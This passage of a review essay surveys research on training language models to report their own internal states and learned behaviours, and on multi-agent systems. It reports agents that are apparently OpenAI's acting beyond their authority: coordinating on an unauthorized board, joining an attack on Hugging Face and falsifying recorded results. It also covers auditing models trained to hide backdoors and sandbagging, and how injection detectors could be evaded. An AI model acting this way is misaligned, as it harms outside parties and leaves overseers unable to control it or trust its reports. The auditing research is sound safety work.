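The result is also a reason to re-examine Li and colleagues' patching scores. Qwen3-8B predicted 64.0% of outcomes with the copied activation and 59.9% without it, so most of its success did not depend on seeing the activation. This need not be harmful bypassing, since the model may have simulated how it would process the text. But a reader who saw only the 64.0% might conclude that the model was reading the activation.

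### Training models to notice an injection

Concept injection is a convenient source of training data because it leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. In half of the injection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. The others contained random noise, no injection, or an injected concept that differed from the one the prompt suggested.

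On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. In the main test, no model reported an injection when there was none. But in a separate test of where to inject the concept, Gemma 2 9B did so in 4% to 6% of runs without an injection. At that rate, most of its "yes" answers would be wrong if injections were rare.

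Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on how far an injection stands out from ordinary variation:

signal-to-noise ratio = strength × size of the vector ÷ usual variation in that direction

This is a simplified version of their formula for a single direction. If a vector adds 1 unit at strength 1 along a direction where activations usually vary by 2, the ratio is 0.5 at strength 1 and 2 at strength 4. Detection should therefore rise sharply once the strength passes some threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

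The models had learned to recognize a particular kind of vector rather than disturbances in general. The researchers calculated vectors for the same concepts in ten other ways and scaled them to the same size. Gemma 2 9B detected up to 96% of the new vectors when they pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but between 1% and 9% when the directions were far apart. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose a method that produces vectors pointing in a very different direction from the training vectors.

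Fine-tuning seems to have redirected a process that already existed in Gemma. In the fine-tuned model, the changes caused by an injection gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the later layers, whatever the injected concept was. Before fine-tuning, a similar process led to a different direction, which did not trigger a report. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that networks carry traces of a disturbance forward even before they learn to report it.

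Noticing an injection didn't help the models resist it. The researchers injected vectors that pushed the models towards a wrong answer to a factual question, and all five models gave that answer more often after the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase may be misleading, because strong injections made the untrained models produce garbled text, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. Even so, the models didn't use what they detected to correct themselves. Singh and colleagues look for this kind of use as a sign of a second-order representation.

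In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. They chose this task because yes-or-no questions had given misleading results. Injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but also, by almost exactly the same amount, when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The ten-sentence task avoids this problem because a general push towards "yes" cannot help a model choose the right sentence.

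For the smallest model, which has a billion weights, average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. The larger models gained less, reaching 34.7% and 28.3%. These averages cover many layers and strengths. At their best settings, the larger models could already locate every injection.

Hahami and colleagues also claim that the skill carried over to a task the model had not been trained on, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The results in individual settings are better evidence for the claim. The trained model was right every time in its best setting, whereas the untrained model never did better than 49.9%. Since the trained model's average was still near 50%, it must have chosen the weaker injection more often than the stronger one in some other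 settings. The training taught the model something about the strength of injections, but not how to compare them reliably.

### What remains of the case for scale

Activation oracles provide the strongest support for Li's hope that skills combine. In ten of twelve tests, they did best when trained on all three types of example, and they found hidden information in altered models without extra training. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so their results cannot show whether a model that learned all three could combine them. The oracle results also suggest another way to save labour, which is to use one explainer for a whole family of related models. Introspection adapters develop this idea for self-reports.

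The case based on data is good but narrower than Li suggests. About 32,000 examples were enough for useful feature descriptions, and a model closely related to the target learned to give equally good ones. Nearly all these experiments used models with 70 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show whether the same amount of data would be enough for the largest commercial models.

Labels can become outdated when training changes the model. Li sees three options: regenerate them continuously, regenerate them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope that the model has not changed much. Replacing 32,000 labels ten times during training would require 320,000 new ones. That might be practical for hints, where each label takes two short runs of the model. Feature descriptions take more computation, since someone has to run the model on a large body of text and have another model describe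 what activates each feature.

How much a model changes depends on the training. In Hahami and colleagues' study, scores on general tests mostly fell by only a few points. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's study, the score of Gemma 2 9B on school-level mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Using the adapter at 90% strength kept the detection rate high but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. Labels describing how the original Gemma solved such problems would be of little use for the trained model.

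Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a copy and keeping the target fixed, so the labels don't go out of date. But the user then talks to one model and gets explanations from another, which partly defeats Li's aim of providing a single interface. Li warns that two systems may contradict each other and leave the user unsure which to believe. In high-stakes cases, Li and colleagues would check the explanations against direct experiments on the model, so resolving the most important disagreements would still require slow methods.

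## One adapter that makes many models report what they learned

Researchers can get labels easily if they decide in advance what a model will learn. Someone who fine-tunes a model to talk about basketball already knows the right answer when they ask it what topic it learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called diff interpretation tuning, where a "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

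The researchers made 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave a model a favourite topic that it mentioned only when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, on 4,660 of the altered models, to make each model name its topic. On the other 100, Qwen3-4B's answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the extra adapter.

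The skill was narrow. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 when Goel and colleagues used it on models that had learned about a news event. They also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that a model can name its topic by activating a variant of the behaviour, whereas finding the code may require working backwards through the circuit that checks for it.

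*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours, and added a stage of preference training. The researchers consider the larger models the most important change.

### From a known behaviour to an unknown one

Suppose the researchers want a model that pushes extended warranties on anyone who asks about buying an appliance (an invented example). They instruct a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to behave this way, and another model discards any answers that don't. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the base model on the remaining answers, so that it recommends warranties without the instruction. They also write a label in the first person, such as "When someone asks about buying an appliance, I push them towards an extended warranty."

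They repeat this for many other behaviours. The full collection has 682 models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
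| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

Next, the researchers train the introspection adapter. For each model, the software combines three sets of numbers:

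weights in use = base model + changes for one behaviour + introspection adapter

The researchers ask the warranty model general questions, such as whether it has any unusual habits, and adjust only the introspection adapter until the answers match the label. Then they replace the warranty changes with those for another behaviour and repeat the process. The same adapter must produce an answer about warranties with one copy of the model and about tidal pools with another, so its answers must depend on something in the copy. To remove obvious clues, the researchers rewrite answers that state a rule outright and mix ordinary conversations into several of the categories.

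The preference stage uses the 10% of behaviours the researchers held back. If the warranty model is one of these, the adapter has not been trained on it, and its reports will vary in quality. Another language model scores each report from 1 to 10. "I recommend extras that people don't need" might score 8, "I try to be helpful" 3, and "I talk about tidal pools" 1. The researchers then apply DPO to pairs of reports in which the preferred one scores at least 7 and at least 2 points more than the other.

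Finally, an auditor receives another team's copy of the same base model and doesn't know what it has learned. The auditor attaches the finished adapter and asks the same general questions. If many of the answers mention warranties, the auditor can test the model with questions about appliances.

### Tests on models that hide their behaviour

The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 concerning behaviours between them, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty. The models had also been trained not to admit these behaviours. In each run, an AI agent investigated one model with one auditing tool and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with activation oracles, the best of the other tools that look inside the model.

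The lead of six percentage points is modest, and the next-best tool needed only the model's input and output text. But the adapter's coverage was wide. Shenoy and colleagues got at least one correct report from 50 of the 56 models by questioning them directly.

They also tried the adapter on nine models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests while appearing normal in ordinary conversation. Nothing in the adapter's training resembled this attack. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one was correct in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the missing refusals but not how they were hidden.

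Another model had learned 52 habits that all served one hidden aim: getting high scores from a reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the habits, compared with two without it. It never mentioned the aim, so an auditor would still have to infer why the model behaved as it did. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, which gave it little training in finding a common purpose behind several.

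### Reports of behaviours that are not there

Introspection adapters produce many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied one to models without implanted behaviours, the models tended to report behaviours from the adapter's training examples. This was especially clear with the original base model. In one of the successful runs on the harmful fine-tunes, the first of the five guesses was a common false report, that the model downplays medical emergencies.

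Shenoy and colleagues tested an introspection adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, the models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single claim of sandbagging would be right only about 19% of the time. The models also usually got the details wrong. For example, they claimed that they would answer questions about current events incorrectly without a password, which is the form that sandbagging took in the adapter's training data. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models of this size for comparison, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have reacted to some other feature of the two models.

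An adapter's reports depend on its training examples as well as on the model it describes. Adding the benign role-play models to the training data lowered the rate of correct reports of harmful behaviours in one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

Preference training improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar models. An auditor may also be able to check each guess by asking yes-or-no questions. A version of the adapter that had also trained on such questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a particular behaviour, though the behaviours tested were similar to those in training.

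### Whether an outsider could do as well

In the abstract of the conference version, Shenoy and colleagues write that the adapter "induces faithful introspection". They are more cautious in the full paper, where they follow Binder and colleagues in defining introspection as gaining facts about oneself that could not be derived from training data alone. They say that future work would have to test whether the adapter lets models do this.

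There is evidence that the models already contain much of the information about what they learned. A very small adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. In a model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers even without an introspection adapter, then faded before the output. With the small adapter, they lasted to the final layer.

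This pattern has a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. The words may be present because the model is preparing to give a safety warning, and the adapter may only turn them into a sentence that begins with "I". The report would then depend on the behaviour, but it would not meet Singh and colleagues' condition that the model represent its own state.

Goel and colleagues argue that information about a weight change is privileged by construction. The question alone doesn't reveal the answer, but an outsider may be able to find it by questioning the model or examining its weights. In their study, OpenAI's o4-mini tried to guess a model's secret topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions. Without the code, o4-mini's guesses averaged 1.38 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B. When the questions included the code, o4-mini did about as well as the adapter, which didn't need the code.

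A fuller test would give an outside model the same training as the introspection adapter. For the warranty model, researchers would train another model of similar ability on the same fine-tuned copies and labels, giving it either each copy's answers to a range of ordinary questions, including some about appliances, or the changes to the copy's weights. They would then compare its descriptions of new copies with the adapter's, using the same amount of computation for both. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* proposes a similar comparison for its own task, with a different model trained to predict the first model's reports. The outside models should include a close relative of the base model, since Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did.

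Training a separate network to read a model's weights is a realistic alternative to self-report. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to classify adapters and predict their performance from their weights alone, without running the base model. The same adapter can be written as many different pairs of matrices, so *W2T* first converts each pair to a standard form. However, its network sorts adapters into known classes and does not describe unfamiliar behaviour in words.

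Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) made the closest existing comparison in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They studied the unintended effects of fine-tuning in 213 models from the public site Hugging Face. For 13 kinds of harmful request, they measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than its base model. They then trained introspection adapters to report the change, and probes to predict it from the model's hidden states. One adapter had a new design that processes the base model's computation and the effects of fine-tuning separately. The table shows average scores out of 100 across several accuracy measures.

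| New in the test | Always the most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Kinds of request | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The probe did better than the standard adapter in two of the three tests. When both the models and the kinds of request were new, the standard adapter barely beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. These results show that a simple classifier can extract much of the same information without the model describing itself. They do not show that someone who sees only text could match the adapter, because a probe has access to the model's hidden states. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that classification alone gives no clear reason to prefer an adapter. The adapter's practical advantage is that it can describe a change in words, and its written reports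 were better than the fine-tuned models' own in every test.

### Confessions about a single answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to train self-report. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it did. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with these numbers without checking the counts, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

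During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a violation. The method doesn't need labels for whether the answer broke a rule, because the scoring model rates how well the confession supports its claims. Introspection adapters, by contrast, depend on behaviours that researchers have implanted and can label with certainty.

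OpenAI reports that, averaged over its tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If the model broke instructions 20% of the time, for example, it would fail to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as when the model did not realize it had made a mistake.

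A confession concerns one answer, while an introspection adapter is meant to reveal lasting tendencies. The warranty model could honestly confess to recommending an unnecessary warranty to one customer without reporting that it does so with everyone. Much of the evidence for a confession is also in the conversation, where another model could find it, for example by counting the words in the letter.

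### What improves with scale

Introspection adapters provide the clearest evidence so far that training models to report their traits works better on larger models. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same five categories of behaviour and tested them on new behaviours from those categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter it stayed below 10% at every size, so the improvement was in the response to training, not in the untrained self-description that Betley and colleagues studied. Some of the gain may have come from larger models learning the implanted behaviours more thoroughly, which would give them more to report.

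Training on more varied behaviours also helped, but mostly with familiar kinds of behaviour. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on new behaviours of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of behaviours in each category mattered much less. With Llama, 40% of the training models were enough to match the full collection's results on AuditBench.

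Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that a standard adapter quickly memorizes its training models. They used 520 copies of Qwen3-14B that Shenoy and colleagues had released. After about 300 training steps, the adapter had seen each copy around 18 times, and its results on AuditBench stopped improving. Their remedy is to average the weights of two copies:

merged changes = λ × changes for behaviour A + (1 − λ) × changes for behaviour B

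Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If A is pushing warranties and B is mentioning tidal pools, the merged model should do some of both, and a language model combines the two labels into one. When merged models made up 75% of the training examples, correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points for the group of AuditBench models that is hardest to audit. Merging can only mix behaviours that researchers have already implanted.

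These results support the reading of "scalable introspection" about method better than the other two readings. Researchers can use a single adapter on any number of fine-tuned copies without further training, and its labels don't go out of date, because they describe behaviours that the researchers put into the copies. But the adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so a developer who moves to a new base model has to fine-tune a new set of copies and train another adapter. Boëlle and colleagues argue that this work is still worthwhile because developers release new base models far less often than new fine-tuned versions.

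The results also support the reading in which introspection improves as models grow, if "introspection" means accurate reports after training. But the size comparison covers only one model family and stops at 14 billion weights, and no outsider took the same test. These studies don't address self-report by a group of agents, since every report comes from one model and is about what that model has learned.

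## Groups of AI agents working on one task

A group of agents can compute something that none of its members knows. Suppose two agents each receive a random bit, and the group outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent A's bit | Agent B's bit | Group's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so someone who sees neither bit can only toss a coin to guess the output. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits:

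uncertainty = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible outputs)

Each output has a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so the uncertainty is −(−½ − ½) = 1 bit. The information that a source gives about the output is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty. If A's bit is 0, the output is still 0 in one row and 1 in another, and the same is true if A's bit is 1. Knowing A's bit leaves the full bit of uncertainty, and so does knowing B's. Knowing both leaves none:

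- information from A alone = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- information from B alone = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- information from A and B together = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Adding the sources one at a time gives the same total. A's bit contributes 0, and B's bit then contributes 1, because B's bit determines the output once A's bit is known.

Each agent can report its own bit perfectly without revealing what the group computed. Someone who knows the rule can work out the answer from both reports, but neither agent did that computation.

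### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to use calculations of this kind whenever they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. Their tool is partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four amounts:

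information from both = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either of two sources, unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information is available only from the two together.

| What the group outputs | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit, when both agents hold the same one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
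| A's bit, whatever B's is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the two bits differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the earlier calculation. The information from A alone is the redundant amount plus A's unique amount. That sum is zero and neither amount can be negative, so both are zero. B's unique amount is zero for the same reason, so the whole bit is synergy.

Real groups are harder to analyse because the decomposition has four unknown amounts and only three equations. Researchers have to define one amount before they can calculate the others. They often set redundancy equal to the amount of information from whichever source gives less. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that there are other definitions, some of which rest on incompatible requirements, and that no definition is best in every case. With six or more sources, the full decomposition is too large to compute, so most studies examine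 pairs or small subsets.

On their criterion, a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This is a weak test for whether something is a cognitive system. A staircase light with a switch at each end also depends on whether two settings match, so it has one bit of synergy. Agents don't have to interact to pass the test. If three agents each toss a coin and a program outputs the majority result, each coin alone gives about 0.19 bits of information about the output. These add up to 0.57 bits, but the three coins together give 1 bit. The difference comes from the program that counts the votes. Something also has to compare the bits in the two-bit group, and if the harness does it, the agents only store them.

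Synergy also does not identify the unit that does the thinking. Riedl and Rosas apply the same decomposition to attention heads inside one model, to groups of agents, and to people working with an AI system. They say that the theory does not determine the parts, outcome or timescale to use, and that researchers must justify their choice of each.

They also point out that synergy is fragile. One wrong bit always makes the two-bit group wrong, whereas redundant information is still available if one source is lost. Hutchins's navigators relied on both synergy and redundancy, since two bearings fixed the ship's position and a third checked it. A group with maximum synergy would have no such check.

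### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's numbers and don't know how many agents are in the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

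Agents do badly in this game when they all think alike. Suppose the target is 53. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all move up to 6, it is 60. They can alternate between the two forever. To hit the target, some agents have to behave differently from the others. For example, seven could guess 5 while three guess 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a name, an occupation, a personality and values. In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

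One of Riedl's tests takes two agents at a time. It calculates how much their current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. Another test uses the group's error, which is the difference between its total and the target:

score = information that the current error gives about the next error − sum of the information that each agent's current guess gives about it

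Suppose the current error gives 0.5 bits of information about the next error, and each of the ten guesses gives 0.03 bits. The score is 0.5 − (10 × 0.03) = 0.2, and a positive score indicates synergy. If the agents behaved more alike, each guess might give 0.08 bits, and the score would fall to 0.5 − (10 × 0.08) = −0.3. The formula counts shared information ten times, so it can miss synergy in a group whose members agree.

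To see what scores chance could produce, Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents, or shifted them in time, and recalculated the scores. Both tests showed synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the error score, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass a well-calibrated test by chance. The pooled result was much stronger in the plain condition than in the theory-of-mind condition. The penalty for shared information may explain this, because the instruction to think about others seems to have aligned the agents' behaviour more closely.

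The theory-of-mind groups stood out on a different measure, how well three agents' current guesses together predict the group's next error. The guesses clearly predicted the error in this condition, but predicted almost nothing in the other two after correction for chance. Even in the theory-of-mind condition, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these agents coordinated by adjusting to their shared feedback rather than through more complex three-way relations. They also kept to distinct roles more than agents in the other conditions, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

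Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups with more of both did better, which fits the example of the navigators, but Riedl cautions that synergy and redundancy develop alongside performance and are hard to separate from it.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 3.1 8B usually kept swinging between too high and too low. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that depended on the other agents.

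Riedl's experiment shows only that a sentence in the prompt can change how the members' behaviour fits together. It doesn't show that groups do better than individuals, and Riedl doesn't claim that it does. One agent working alone could find the target by repeatedly halving the range, and in preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition. The agents exchanged no messages and shared no files, so the game leaves out most of what Hutchins studied.

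### What voting achieves without any interaction

In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) asks what agents gain from interacting, compared with copies of one agent that answer separately and vote. A "cell" is a small language model with fixed weights, a limited memory and a message interface. Ferreira varies only the number of cells and how they communicate. Voting is the null model, which gives the result to expect if communication adds nothing.

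Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what voting can do. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors, the number of independent voters to which N copies are equivalent is:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In one test on arithmetic problems, the errors of copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 had a correlation of about 0.63. At that correlation, sixteen copies were equivalent to 16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.63), or about 1.5 independent voters, and sixty-four copies would be equivalent to only about 1.6. Raising the temperature made the copies' errors less alike and voting more useful, even though each copy became less accurate. At the highest temperature tested, a single copy was right 47% of the time and the vote was right 63% of the time. The correct answer could win without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

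Ferreira then compared voting with three popular ways of letting agents interact, at the same total cost in tokens.

| Method | Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 separate answers | 52% |
| Debate | 4 cells, 4 rounds | 50% |
| Shared blackboard | 4 cells, 4 rounds | 50% |
| Chain of revisions | 16 stages | 50% |

With 60 problems, a gap of two percentage points is about one problem, and the margin of error allows for a benefit from interaction of up to seven points. But when Ferreira used the entire token budget for more independent votes, voting scored about nine points higher than all three. The cells were tiny by current standards and a single cell could often do the task, so the result is weak evidence about large models working on long projects. It does show why a claim that agents "collaborate" needs a comparison with voting on the same token budget.

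Ferreira proposes a stronger test, using tasks that no single cell can do. If a cell working alone almost never succeeds, voting won't help, so any success by the group must come from interaction. The two-bit problem is similar on a small scale. Each agent alone can only guess, but a single one-bit message lets the recipient answer correctly every time.

Ferreira built a clear test for a capacity that belongs only to the group by scattering clues across documents too long for one cell's memory. The 1.5-billion-weight cells failed once there were more than about three clues, which was also when they relayed fewer than half of the facts they received. Cells with 3 billion weights could relay ten facts at once more than half of the time, but they did not solve the task reliably either. Their messages grew wordy over several rounds, and the running answer drifted.

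### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

If the two-bit group gives a wrong answer, an agent passed on the wrong bit. The answer doesn't show which agent did, because changing either bit would correct it. In longer tasks, investigators have to read the log to find the mistake, which may look reasonable until several steps later.

Cemri and colleagues classified such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they found 14 types in seven agent frameworks. Problems in how developers specified the system made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and poor checking of results 21.3%. Other summaries disagree on how many runs the classification was based on, from 150 tasks to more than 1,600 annotated logs, perhaps because they describe different versions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI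 Agents* (2025) notes that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve the problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues also doubt that more capable models will be enough, since capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organization.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can trace a particular failure to the agent and step responsible. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If one agent misreads a web page at step 4 and another miscalculates at step 9, but only correcting the calculation would have saved the task, the decisive error is at step 9.

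Three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive step in 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Most of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five specialized agents. The labelling took the experts about 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

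The researchers then had language models examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake they saw, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. For the longer logs of the hand-built system, the best method found the step only 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not solve the problem.

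If summarizing its own log is the closest a group can come to introspection, these figures are the closest thing to a test of group introspection. Zhang and colleagues compare the task to self-reflection when the model doesn't know the correct answer to the original question. But their judge was not a member of the group, and a member would have no advantage over that judge if the log contained everything relevant.

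Low accuracy may partly reflect how the question is posed. Zhang and colleagues ask which one agent and which one step caused a failure, but more than a third of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' classification arose between agents. When Hutchins's navigators left deviation out of their calculations, the error was in their shared procedure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) accounts for this by giving one failure several labels, since causes can interact. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs.

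*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that keep their information private and act for different people. Some of its failure types, such as the team never discovering that one agent has a useful capability, have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. This failure would be especially hard to trace from a shared log, because the log never contained the missing information. Researchers are still developing methods, including *DCFA* (2026), for attributing failures. The accuracy figures from 2025 come from much older models, so they are not a reliable guide to what the best current models can do.

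### A message board with 70,000 messages and files

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done.

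The agents developed conventions for sharing information. They began messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these first. They signed messages with names they had chosen, addressed replies to particular agents, and split files into fragments that others could reassemble. They used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to mark who could change a shared file and when.

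These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file disappeared while the agent that owned it was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how long the team had waited before and announced a countdown to restoring the file. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner thanked it after returning. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

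The board also worked as a memory. A technical reset could return an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, and some agents seem to have kept copies of their notes there for this reason. After a reset, an agent could read what it had written, much as Hutchins's pilots could read a speed from the dial instead of remembering it.

METR traced how one of the conventions spread. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and set up its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the earlier one. In its written reasoning, it considered introducing this as a new convention. A teammate left a message there about five hours after that, and by the next day other agents were copying the idea.

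Hutchins had to infer from recordings how his navigators' division of labour arose. METR also had the agents' written reasoning, which suggests that this invention was deliberate. No one planned its spread. But written reasoning is a kind of self-report, and may leave out some of what led an agent to act.

### How the investigators reconstructed it

METR worked from a copy of the board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and private reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, from which the investigators recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They matched messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. At first they did not know whether a name always belonged to the same agent. After OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author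 and found that a name usually did belong to the same agent.

The investigators checked how complete their records were by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they contained only a little over 90% of the activity. The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

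Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents, and the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could check only part of the agents' work by hand and could not rule out that they had been deceptive, particularly since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident.

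The records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. The falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. Some agents had also communicated outside the board.

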